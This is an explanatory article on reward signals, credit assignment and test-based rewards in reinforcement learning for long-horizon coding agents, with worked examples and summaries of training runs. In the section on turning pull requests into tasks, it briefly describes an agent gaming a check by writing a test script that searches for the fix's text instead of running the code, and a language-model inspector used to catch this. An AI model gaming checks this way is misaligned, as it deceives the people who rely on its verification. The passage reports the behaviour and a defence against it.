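# Reward signals and credit assignment for long-horizon LLM coding agents

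## How coding agents learn from delayed feedback

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read and edit files in a codebase and run commands. It chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one. Current agents learn much of their skill through reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and shifts towards the behaviour that scored higher.

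Coding agents usually receive their reward late. An agent may act a hundred times before a test suite runs on the finished code, and the tests then give one result for the whole attempt. Training has to use that result to change the particular choices that caused it. This requires working out how much each action contributed to the outcome, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. The problem is older than language models, but long coding tasks are a hard case of it.

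### One bug fix, from prompt to patch

In a hypothetical but ordinary task, a Python library produces weekly usage reports, and a user complains that the totals are off by an hour in weeks when the clocks change. The bug is in a small helper function that converts local time to UTC. The report module and several other parts of the library call this helper.

The agent starts from a prompt that contains the complaint and a description of its tools. At turn 1 it searches the code for the word "weekly", and at turn 2 it opens the report module. At turn 3 it mistakenly concludes that the report module adds up the hours incorrectly, and it edits the loop that adds them. It never opens the helper. In turns 4 to 63 it carries out the mistaken plan competently. It reads the code that uses the report, repairs an import it broke, writes a small test that passes because it rests on the same misunderstanding,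 and runs the library's older tests. At turn 64 it submits its patch. A test suite hidden from the agent then runs. All 210 older tests pass, but the two tests for this bug fail.

A turn is one message by the agent, usually with a tool call (a request to run a command or change a file), followed by the environment's response. A rollout, which many papers call a "trajectory", is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final state of the code. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) writes the policy as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, the probability of action $a_t$ at turn $t$ given the history $h_t$ of all earlier actions and tool outputs. The agent sees only that history. It can't see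 the machine's files and running processes until a command shows some of them, so a faulty helper can go unread for 64 turns.

The verifier is whatever judges the agent's work during training, here the hidden test suite. Its output, the verdict, is 210 passes and two failures, with error messages. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase, and someone has to decide how to compute it from the verdict. Golubev and colleagues set it to 1 if the final patch passes the tests and 0 otherwise, with no reward at earlier turns (in training they also subtract a penalty for overlong rollouts). Under that rule, the clock-change patch gets 0, the same as an empty patch.

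### The policy gradient

A policy acts partly at random. Run it ten times on the same bug and it will take ten different routes, some of which may end in a correct patch. Reinforcement learning exploits this variation. The basic recipe is an algorithm called REINFORCE, which dates from 1992 and which Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, place at the root of the methods now in use. For a rollout of $T$ turns its update, the policy gradient, has this form:

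$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $J$ is the average reward it earns. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make action $a_t$ more likely. The advantage $A_t$ is how much better the action did than expected. Training raises or lowers each action's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, so actions that did better than expected become more likely in similar situations and those that did worse become less likely.

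An action is a string of tokens, the word fragments a language model writes. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum, and the training update weights every token in the action equally. The update excludes text the model did not write. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a training method for agents that repair failed patches, gives prompts and tool output zero weight, and most other systems have to do something similar.

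An action is better than expected if its average reward exceeds the value function $V(h)$, which is the average reward the current policy would go on to earn from history $h$. If the policy fixes the clock-change bug in 30% of its attempts, the value at the prompt is 0.30. $Q(h, a)$ is the average reward after taking action $a$ at history $h$, and the exact advantage is $Q(h,a) - V(h)$.

In practice nobody knows these values, so training methods subtract an estimate of the typical reward, called the baseline, from the reward each rollout received. With a baseline of 0.30, a rollout that passes gets an advantage of +0.70 and one that fails gets −0.30. Without a baseline, passing rollouts would get +1 and failing ones 0, so failures would have no effect on the weights. As long as the baseline does not depend on the action taken, subtracting it leaves the average direction of the update unchanged,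 and a well-chosen baseline makes individual updates less noisy. Some methods train a second network to predict the value. GRPO, the usual starting point in recent work on coding agents, instead compares each rollout's reward with those of other rollouts of the same task.

### Sixty-four turns and one mistake

Suppose we could measure the value at every point of the failed bug fix. It might be 0.30 at the prompt and still 0.30 after turn 2. After turn 3 it drops to 0.02, because the agent is now unlikely to notice its error, and by the end it is 0. Each turn's advantage is the change in value over that turn, so turn 3 gets about −0.28 and the 61 turns after it get a total of −0.02.

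The tests return only a 0 at turn 64, and the simplest way to use it is to give all 64 turns an advantage of −0.30. That is nearly the right correction for turn 3, but it also penalizes searching the code, reading the callers and running the older tests, all of which the agent should keep doing. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit-assignment methods, describes the same situation, in which one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

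Training can still work under these conditions because it averages over many rollouts. The agent also runs the older tests in successful attempts, where that action gets +0.70, so over enough attempts its rewards and penalties roughly cancel. The agent blames the report module almost only in failed attempts, so the penalties on that action add up. This takes many rollouts, each of which occupies a model and a sandboxed machine for minutes. It is not entirely clear how fast the noise grows with the number of turns. In one passage, Zhang estimates that the signal per action is about a hundred times worse over 100 turns than in a one-turn task. In another, Zhang takes the safer position that there is no universal multiplier, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions vary together.

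A reward based only on the final outcome can also reinforce bad steps in successful rollouts. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-MILE* that a passing attempt may include redundant searches or edits that temporarily broke working code, while a failing one may have located the bug correctly. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a post from the company behind the Cursor code editor, describes a model that calls a nonexistent tool, gets an error message, and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake has almost no effect on the final reward, so training on that reward does little to correct it.

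The mistake at turn 3 in the invented example is early, but within the range found in studies of failed rollouts. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failures, counts a step as a decisive error if a correct action in its place, with all earlier steps unchanged and the rest going well, would have turned failure into success. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) locates the decisive step in 47 failed rollouts by continuing them from intermediate points. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through, which would be about turn 18 in a 64-turn rollout. Four of the 47 rollouts lost the task within the first five steps, and none lost it only at the last step. The example is also unusual in showing no explicit sign of failure after the first edit, since 40 of the 47 rollouts did show one. Most of the others ended as the clock-change fix does, with the agent submitting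 a patch that does not solve the problem.

Even when a failure does produce a visible sign, the sign can appear well after the cause. *Failure as a Process* (2026) marks three moments in a failed rollout: the decisive error, the point after which the agent does not recover, and the first visible symptom. In its worked example, these fall at steps 4, 7 and 14. The lag also misleads automatic diagnosis. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a tool for finding the decisive step and reports that it does worst when the error lies in an early plan. In those cases, the tool tends to pick the later step where the flawed plan first shows up in the code. Any method that tries to attribute a failure to an early turn faces the same difficulty.

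### From single answers to hundreds of turns

Language models used to learn from shorter attempts. In the first wave of reinforcement learning on them, around 2022 and 2023, people compared pairs of answers, a reward model learned to predict their preferences, and the language model trained against its scores. Zhang puts a typical answer then at about 500 tokens. The second wave replaced the preference score with a check on correctness, mostly in mathematics. The model wrote one long chain of reasoning, and a program compared the final answer with the known one. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in early 2025, averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. A single reward has to cover all of that text, but formally it is still one turn, since nothing outside the model responds until the answer is complete.

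SWE-RL, an early 2025 system, trained a model on real software issues but had it write the whole patch in one pass. Golubev and colleagues argue that this avoids the difficulty of multi-step interaction, and their August 2025 work was among the first to train on the full interactive task. They started from Qwen2.5-72B, an open model that solved 11% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from public Python projects. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful rollouts raised its score to 20%, and reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward then raised it to 39%. Scores have since risen much higher (Cui and colleagues list 96.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5), but the experiment showed that a single pass-or-fail result at the end of each rollout is enough to train a multi-turn agent.

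Meanwhile, rollouts had been getting longer. With *SWE-agent* (2024), one of the first widely used sets of tools for such agents, GPT-4 averaged 14.7 turns on the SWE-bench tasks it solved. Zhang's survey cites a later SWE-bench setup that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Cui and colleagues logged 455,362 turns over 9,600 training rollouts, or about 47 each. Cursor describes rollouts that can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. Some rollouts are also far longer than average. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that most combinations of model and task averaged between 12 and 62 turns, but one model ran to 786 turns on a data-analysis benchmark.

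Some of these token counts cover everything in the model's context, including tool output, while others cover only what the model wrote. Length also varies with the model. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports medians of 39 to 42 turns for a 30-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench tasks and 70 to 74 for a 550-billion-parameter model of the same family. Training can make rollouts longer or shorter. Plain GRPO increased the length of Cui and colleagues' agent's rollouts from 79.6 to 113.5 turns on SWE-bench Verified, even though the amount of text the agent wrote fell by more than a third. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that the median rollout on one set of long tasks fell from 150 steps to 98 after reinforcement learning. Rollouts now typically take a few dozen to a few hundred turns, and one score per rollout provides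 little information at any of those lengths.

### Judge, verdict and charge

Anyone who trains a coding agent has to decide who or what judges its work, what information the feedback contains, and which actions get credit or blame. These choices are largely independent, so a method that improves one may leave the others unchanged.

A test suite evaluated the clock-change patch, but another language model or the user who complained could have done so instead. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that covers correctness, succinctness and good engineering practice. Ordinary tests reveal little about succinctness or engineering practice.

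The same test run could yield a bare fail, a list of which tests failed, or a written account of why. Liufu and colleagues deliberately keep these separate, using the binary outcome to set the reward and putting the error messages in the prompt for a second attempt. Cui and colleagues use the individual test results because, they argue, a pass-or-fail outcome discards detail the verifier already has.

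Credit assignment means deciding which parts of a rollout the final reward should affect. Cursor's report describes applying the reward to every token the model produced in the rollout, including the summaries it writes for itself when its context fills up. At the other extreme, a method might try to find the turn where the agent went wrong and correct only that turn.

Feedback has a short horizon when training judges an action by what happens in the same turn or within a few turns, and a long horizon when training judges it by consequences that may be dozens or hundreds of turns away, such as the final test results. Some authors use "horizon" differently. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines it as the number of sequential decisions a task requires, whatever the training method. The paper also distinguishes horizon from context length, the amount of text a model can attend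 to at once, because an agent that keeps summarising its work can complete a long task in a short context. A task that is long in this sense, such as one with 64 turns, can have either kind of feedback. Checking right after turn 3 that the edited file still runs would give short-horizon feedback, but that check would have approved the edit that later made the task fail.

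## Spreading one final score over a whole run

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common way to train on a final test result, gives every action in a rollout the same advantage and does not try to find the turn that went wrong. Its baseline is the average reward of a group of rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics problems as an alternative to PPO, an older algorithm that relies on a value network.

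For $G$ rollouts of one task with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = R_i - \bar{R}, \qquad \bar{R} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma_R$, plus a tiny constant $\delta$ that prevents division by zero:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \delta}$$

Papers use the name GRPO for both. Golubev and colleagues write it with the division and Zhang writes it without.

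Suppose the agent attempts the clock-change bug eight times. In two rollouts it fixes the time-conversion helper and passes, and in the other six it edits the report module and fails. Subtracting the average reward of 0.25 gives +0.75 for each passing rollout and −0.25 for each failing one. Dividing by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$, gives about +1.73 and −0.58. Every token the model wrote in a rollout, from the first search to the final submission, gets that rollout's value.

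| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass / a fail | After division by $\sigma_R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.38 / −2.65 |

Some systems compare each rollout's score with the average of the other seven instead of all eight. In the example, this "leave-one-out" baseline gives +0.86 and −0.29, which is the undivided advantage times 8/7. If the group size is fixed, the only effect is a slightly larger step.

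The division matters more, because it changes how much each task counts. A lone success among eight attempts gets +2.65 after division, while a success on a task the agent solves half the time gets +1.00. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the exact difference for pass-or-fail rewards and large groups. If $p$ is the pass rate on a task, Dr. GRPO raises the average of $p$, whereas GRPO raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. A small improvement in $p$ is then weighted by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a 50% pass rate and about 7 at 2% or 98%. The extra weight could be useful on tasks the agent almost never solves, but it is harder to defend on tasks the agent almost always solves, which get just as much.

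Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length. The original GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each rollout, then over rollouts. If one failed rollout has 20,000 tokens and another has 80,000, each token in the longer one gets a quarter of the penalty as each token in the shorter one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this weaker penalty on long failures may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers kept getting longer during training. One remedy is to divide by a constant instead. Another, which Golubev and colleagues took from a GRPO variant called DAPO, is to average over all tokens in the batch. With either remedy, a long rollout has more total influence on the weights than a short one.

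### What the shared number gets wrong

Suppose all eight rollouts ran for 64 turns and each of the six failures contains one mistake, the edit to the report module. Six of the 384 turns in the failures are then mistakes, and the other 378 get the same −0.25 as those six.

Most of this undeserved penalty cancels within the group because the advantages add up to zero. All eight rollouts run the older tests, so the total advantage for that action is 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0. The total is +1.5 for opening the helper and −1.5 for editing the report module. In a real network the cancellation is only approximate, because each rollout reaches the action through a different history.

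Training can still reward or penalize an irrelevant action by chance. Suppose four of the eight rollouts also read the changelog, which doesn't affect the result. There is a 21% chance that both passing rollouts are among those four, which gives reading the changelog a total of +1.0. There is also a 21% chance that neither is, which gives it −1.0. In the remaining 57% of cases, the total is zero. These errors average out over many groups, so what matters in practice is how many rollouts that takes.

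It takes few rollouts to detect the effect of an important choice. Suppose half of all attempts open the helper, and these pass 45% of the time while the rest pass 5% of the time. Attempts that open the helper then have an average advantage of +0.20. Individual rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so about 25 such rollouts are enough to put the measured average two standard errors above zero. By the same calculation, detecting the effect of a bad tool call that lowers the chance of passing by one percentage point takes about 7,500 rollouts containing that call. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), which trains a 9-billion-parameter model with settings typical of current academic work, uses 10,240 rollouts in the entire run (80 updates of 16 tasks with 8 rollouts each).

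Cursor describes one such small mistake, a call to a nonexistent tool. In Composer 2.5, Cursor addressed it by adding written hints at the turn where the mistake occurred.

Groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward are a separate problem. If all eight rollouts fail, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The chance of this is $0.98^8$, or 85%, at a pass rate of 2%, 66% at 5%, and 6% at 30%. Likewise, an agent that passes 98% of the time has no failures in 85% of its groups. Adding more rollouts of the same kind helps little, since doubling the group to 16 at a 2% pass rate still leaves 72% of groups without a success.

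*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a leave-one-out baseline gives the same zeros, and that failed rollouts in such a group may differ greatly in how well they debug. An attempt that found the faulty helper but got one sign wrong counts the same as an attempt that never looked outside the report module.

Trainers mostly deal with these groups by choosing which tasks to train on. *EvoTrainer* (2026) removes what it calls dead groups before each update and finds this especially important in software tasks, where hidden tests can leave a large share of groups uninformative. Golubev and colleagues sample ten rollouts per task and drop the rollouts with zero advantage. For the second stage of training, they also removed tasks that the agent had never solved and tasks it already solved about two-thirds of the time. Filtering keeps uninformative rollouts out of the update,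 but generating them has already used compute. The task set also has to change as the agent improves. Composer 2.5 came to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor had to keep selecting and creating harder ones during the run.

### Composer 2

Cursor's Composer 2 is a large commercial example of the method. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, continued its pretraining on code, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks meant to resemble real sessions in its editor. It samples a fixed number of rollouts per prompt and never trains on the same prompt twice. The reward also has terms for style and length, but each rollout still gets a single total.

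Following Dr. GRPO, Cursor uses neither division. It leaves out the standard deviation because of those extra reward terms. Suppose all eight rollouts pass, and one loses 0.01 for an untidy comment. The group's standard deviation is then about 0.0033, and dividing by it gives the untidy rollout an advantage of −2.65. In the table above, the one failing rollout in a group where seven passed gets the same advantage. The division removes the size of the difference, so a slightly untidy patch and a broken one get the same correction. Without the division, the untidy rollout's advantage is about −0.009.

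Long rollouts also make it inefficient to wait for a whole batch to finish before updating the weights, because most machines would sit idle while the slowest few rollouts completed their several hundred turns. Cursor therefore generates rollouts and updates weights at the same time, on separate machines. By the time a rollout ends, the policy has changed since it generated the first turns. The rollout is then stale, or "off-policy", and the policy gradient formula no longer strictly applies, because it assumes that the current policy chose the actions.

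The standard correction multiplies each token's contribution by a ratio, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. It then clips the ratio so that no token has an outsized effect. Correcting token by token is an approximation, and a single ratio for the whole action would be mathematically more accurate, but small differences between the policies compound over many tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the whole action has become about 21,000 times more likely, and a correction that large is useless in practice.

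Cursor's main defence against stale rollouts is to send new weights to the generating machines after every training step. Those machines can load the weights in the middle of a rollout. If four updates arrive during a 64-turn rollout, the last turns come from the newest weights and only the first turns are four versions old. Without mid-rollout loading, all 64 turns would be four versions old. One drawback is that no single policy generated the whole rollout. Another is that the early turns are still the stalest, and the decisive mistake in a failed rollout often falls in the first third.

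The training and generating machines can compute different probabilities for the same token, even with identical weights. Composer 2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and tiny numerical differences can lead the trainer to pick different subnetworks than the generating machine did. Cursor records the subnetworks chosen during generation and has the trainer reuse them, except for those that the trainer's own routing scores make implausible.

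Cursor also changed how it measures the policy's drift. GRPO penalizes the policy for moving too far from a reference model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *DeepSeekMath* estimates this divergence from the probability ratio $r$ as $r - \log r - 1$, which is never negative and varies little while the two models are close. Cursor notes that the variance of this estimate becomes extremely large once the models are far apart, and it uses the simpler $-\log r$.

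### Summaries that share the reward

A rollout can outgrow the model's context window. Cassano and Rush explain how Cursor handles this in *Training Composer for longer horizons*. When the context reaches a fixed length, the system inserts a request for a summary. The model thinks in a scratch space and writes the summary, and the rollout continues from there with some stored state, such as the current plan and the remaining tasks. This may happen several times on a hard task. Each rollout becomes a chain of separate generations, and all of them, including the summaries, receive the same final reward.

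A summary does not itself change the code. It is useful only through its effect on later turns, so it is hard to judge when the model writes it and well suited to a reward based on the final outcome. Summaries that preserve what the agent needs appear more often in successful chains than in failed ones.

Cassano and Rush compared the trained summaries with those produced by a carefully tuned prompt thousands of tokens long. The tuned prompt's summaries averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's prompt is little more than an instruction to summarise the conversation, and its summaries average about 1,000 tokens. On hard software tasks, the trained summaries halved the error introduced by compressing the context, whether summarising began at 80,000 tokens or at 40,000, where summaries are more frequent. In one test, an early version of the model worked for 170 turns to get Doom running on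 a simulated processor, compressing more than 100,000 tokens into about 1,000 along the way.

The comparison shows that training improves summaries, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the credit-assignment rule, since a different rule might have improved them as much or more. Here too, every part of a run gets the same score regardless of its quality. In the clock-change task, a summary written at turn 40 might accurately record that the agent has edited the report module and believes the bug is there. The summary would get the same −0.25 as the bad plan it describes, even though the summary itself is good. *ReSum* (2025) uses the same rule for agents that search the web. Another model checks the final answer, and each segment between summaries gets the advantage of the whole rollout.

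### Average and best-of-K results

During Composer 2's reinforcement learning, both its average score and its best-of-K score (the best result of K attempts at a task) rose on held-out tasks. Researchers watch best-of-K because many suspect that this kind of training only makes a model more consistent at what it could already do, in which case the average should rise while best-of-K stays flat. Cursor takes the rise in both as a sign that training increased the range of problems the model can solve.

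Other coding agents show the same pattern. Golubev and colleagues' agent solved 43.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in at least one of ten attempts after fine-tuning, and 58.4% after reinforcement learning. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model using GRPO and a reward with two weighted parts. It reports that scores rose from the base model's 31.9% to 43.0% for single attempts, and from 46.7% to 60.7% for the best of eight.

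These results rule out the simplest form of the suspicion, but they are weaker evidence for new abilities than they look. If a model solves a task in 1% of its attempts, the best of eight attempts succeeds about 8% of the time. If training raises the single-attempt rate to 10%, the best of eight succeeds 57% of the time, although the model could already solve the task. Best-of-K at small K therefore rises even when training only makes rare solutions common. Whether training adds new solutions or makes rare ones common hardly matters to a user, but it matters a lot to someone choosing training tasks, because GRPO can't reinforce a solution the model never produces.

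The final Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's internal benchmark, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. The gain includes the effect of the extra pretraining, so the shared final reward doesn't account for all of it.

### Two runs on real bugs

*DeepSWE* (2025) is an earlier success that used only test outcomes. Together AI and the Agentica research team trained the open model Qwen3-32B on 4,500 real software tasks without first fine-tuning it on example solutions. A rollout earned 1 if the patch passed the selected tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise. Each update used 64 tasks with 8 rollouts each. After 200 updates, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 23% to 42%.

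The team used a modified GRPO with a leave-one-out baseline, no division by the standard deviation, a constant length divisor and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. It also excluded from the update any rollout that hit a limit on time, turns or context. The team reasoned that an agent can stumble on a correct patch early, then edit unrelated files until it runs out of turns, and still pass. Rewarding that rollout would reinforce the aimless editing too. In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, the exclusion prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. Cursor tried excluding only rollouts that exceeded the maximum length and saw no benefit at small scale.

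The trained agent developed some useful habits that were not rewarded directly. It looked for edge cases and ran the repository's existing tests. It also used around 2,000 tokens of thought to locate a bug, but only 100 to 200 on routine steps such as scrolling through a file. These are anecdotes from selected rollouts, but they fit the explanation of averaging above, since careful checking would appear more often in attempts that pass.

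A similar recipe can fail completely. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks, using plain GRPO and a pass-or-fail reward. Within 30 updates, the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell from 0.42 to 0.03. A value near zero means the policy almost always writes the same thing. The model's outputs shrank to about four tokens.

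Verma blames the shortage of successes, combined with the lack of anything to keep entropy up. That seems right, but the damage must have come from the few groups that contained a success, because groups in which every rollout fails have zero advantages and cannot change the policy. Plain GRPO magnifies the advantages in those few groups. A lone pass in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65 on every token, including any useless text it contains. This run also had no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

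Five more versions followed. The second added that penalty and a technique to limit the loss of entropy, and the run did not collapse. The fourth added partial rewards for activity such as running commands and producing a diff, which gave the first stable reward signal. The fifth collapsed again after about 20 updates. The sixth remained stable for 146 updates but learned nothing. Its average reward went from about 0.196 to 0.181, and only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. The partial rewards had restored some differences in reward within groups, but those differences reflected how active each attempt was, and the more active attempts fixed no more bugs.

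Verma ranks the sparse reward as the critical cause of the failure to learn. Next come the misaligned partial rewards and the model's limited capacity, followed by the small number of tasks and the use of one score for all turns. Verma argues that a model of this size rarely solves bugs that span a whole repository and that reinforcement learning can't supply an ability the model lacks, but limits the claim to this setup.

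The limit is necessary because other small models have learned. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* gets a 14-billion-parameter coding model to 31.2% on SWE-bench Verified. In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on 1,600 tasks with artificially inserted bugs. Reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's score from 5.8% to 9.2% and the larger model's from 7.0% to 11.8%. These gains are modest and start from low scores. Both models had first been fine-tuned on a stronger model's successful rollouts on tasks from the same collection.

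Verma also attributes the success of DeepSWE and similar systems to denser environments and a better signal. For DeepSWE, that can't mean a denser reward, since its reward was the same single 0 or 1 at the end. DeepSWE did have a larger model, sixteen times as many tasks, and a starting policy that already solved a fair number of real bugs. The choice of tasks also mattered, because when the DeepSWE team tried two other task collections, many groups contained no success and the agent improved little.

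Verma's ranking also leaves out the difference in turn limits. The sixth version allowed at most ten turns per rollout, while DeepSWE's evaluation allowed 100. GPT-4 with SWE-agent averaged 14.7 turns on the SWE-bench tasks it solved, so ten turns may have been too few for a model of any size to fix some of the bugs. The sixth version introduced the cap together with four other changes, so we can't tell from this run how much the cap mattered.

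Verma rates the shared score as only a medium cause. The arithmetic supports this rating, because dividing the final reward more finely among ten turns would not have helped in a group where every reward was zero.

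## Test results as the reward

The methods described so far assume the 0 or 1 at the end of a rollout is correct. For most coding agents, that number comes from a test suite, usually one that a programmer wrote for another purpose. If the tests pass an incorrect patch or fail a correct one, every turn in the rollout is wrongly credited or blamed.

### From a merged pull request to a training task

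Most training tasks based on real software begin as pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review and merge if they accept them. A pull request that fixes a reported bug provides nearly everything a training task needs. The bug report describes the problem, the change shows one way to solve it, and the tests that came with the change can check other attempts.

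Suppose a maintainer of the library in the clock-change example fixed the time-conversion helper in a pull request and added two tests for weeks when the clocks change. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, describe a pipeline built at Alibaba's Qwen team, which would turn that pull request into a task as follows:

1. A language model splits the change into a fix patch (the edit to the helper) and a test patch (the two new tests). The pipeline discards pull requests that contain no tests.
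2. The pipeline restores the code to its state before the fix and adds the new tests. An agent then installs whatever the library needs and writes a script that runs the tests and returns only pass or fail.
3. The pipeline runs the script on the old code, where it must fail, and on the fixed code, where it must pass. If either result is wrong, the agent tries again with that feedback.
4. The bug report becomes the prompt. In training, the coding agent starts from the old code, and the script decides whether its patch earns a reward.

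Letting the agent retry at step 3 raised the share of pull requests that yielded a working task from 82.6% to 94%.

The agent that builds the task can game the before-and-after check by writing a script that only searches the source file for the text of the fix. Such a script fails on the old code and passes on the new code without running either. The pipeline therefore uses a language model to inspect each script and reject any that doesn't execute the code. When Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as the builder, 85.0% of pull requests yielded a script that passed the before-and-after check, and 77.8% yielded one that also passed the inspection.

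Automation has made these datasets much larger. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) provided 2,438 tasks from 11 Python repositories. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) turned 6 million pull requests into 100,000 tasks. Chen and colleagues began with 33.3 million pull requests, filtered them to about a million, and ended with 807,693 tasks from more than 52,000 repositories.

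The filters also shape what an agent practises. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) accepts only projects with an active history, signs of wide use (such as more than 100 stars on GitHub), a recognisable testing framework and over 10,000 lines of code. The pull request must resolve a reported issue and change the test files. These requirements are sensible, but they exclude most untested code, where users may need an agent's help just as much.

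### Wrong patches that pass and correct patches that fail

The before-and-after check runs the script on only two versions of the code, the old one and the maintainer's fix. In training, the same script grades every patch the agent writes, and it can pass an incorrect patch (a false positive) or fail a correct one (a false negative).

The clock-change task could produce both false positives and false negatives. If the two new tests cover only the spring change, a patch that adjusts only that week will pass even though the autumn totals remain wrong, and training will reinforce the bad diagnosis along with everything else in the rollout. If the tests call the helper with a new argument that the maintainer happened to name `tz_rule`, a correct repair that uses another name will fail, and training will discourage a good diagnosis.

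Random errors would only weaken the training signal. If a fraction $\alpha$ of wrong patches pass and a fraction $\beta$ of correct patches fail, a correct patch earns on average $1 - \alpha - \beta$ more than a wrong one. If both rates are 10%, the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.8, and detecting it takes roughly 1.6 times as many rollouts.

Test errors are rarely random, though, because a flawed test applies the same wrong criterion to every rollout of its task. Suppose all eight rollouts repair the helper correctly, but only one chooses the name the test requires, `tz_rule`. That rollout gets an advantage of +0.875 and the other seven get −0.125 each, so the update teaches the agent to guess the name. If no rollout guesses it, all eight advantages are zero and the task only wastes compute. False negatives therefore damage the policy only in tasks where at least one rollout passes.

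*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, 2026) reports worse mismatches than this in existing collections. One task's whole instruction is "do-while loop", but its tests also require a new bitwise operator. Another instruction refers the reader to a private Slack channel. In a third task, the agent has to fix an import that fails when an optional package is missing, but the tests check unrelated plasma physics calculations. A fourth has a test that expects a spelling mistake in the program's output.

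A proof checker could remove much of this uncertainty, but it needs a formal specification, which bug reports don't include. A more practical approach is to check whether the tests catch faulty code. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* does this for the tests an agent writes to check its own patch, which tend to reflect the agent's misunderstanding, as the small test in the clock-change rollout did. The training system makes faulty variants of the patch, adds failed patches from other rollouts of the same task, and rewards the agent when its test catches them.

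On a fixed set of patches, only 26.8% of those that passed the untrained model's tests were correct. Training raised this to 41.7%. The trained model's tests rejected 87.4% of the incorrect patches, compared with 73.0% for a version trained only by imitation. Most patches that passed were still wrong, which suggests that such tests would be hard to use as the main reward. The training reward gives a correct patch a weight of 3.0, while all the other terms together can move the score by at most 2.6, so a wrong patch with a strict test can't earn more than a correct patch.

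### Checking the tasks before training

To find bad tasks at scale, the Qwen team built another agent, called a quality judge. The judge works inside the task's sandbox, where it can read the repository, run commands and inspect the test script. It assesses whether the instruction is clear enough for an engineer to attempt a fix and whether the tests check what the instruction requires. Its prompt distinguishes tests that are stricter than the instruction, which cause false negatives, from tests that are too lenient, which cause false positives.

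The team compared the judge's labels with those of human annotators. Going by the names of the two criteria, a good task is the positive case, so precision is the share of tasks approved by the judge that the annotators also approved, and recall is the share of tasks approved by the annotators that the judge also approved. All three versions below take a majority vote of three judgements by Qwen-Max.

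| Judge | Clear instruction, precision / recall | Matching tests, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| With worked examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| With examples and the maintainer's patch | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

The judge is reliable at identifying unclear instructions but much less reliable at identifying mismatched tests, because it has to infer from the source code which behaviour the tests exercise. Even for the version of the judge with the most information, annotators had rejected about a quarter of the tasks it approved on this criterion. Filtering with this judge reduces the errors in the reward but leaves many in place.

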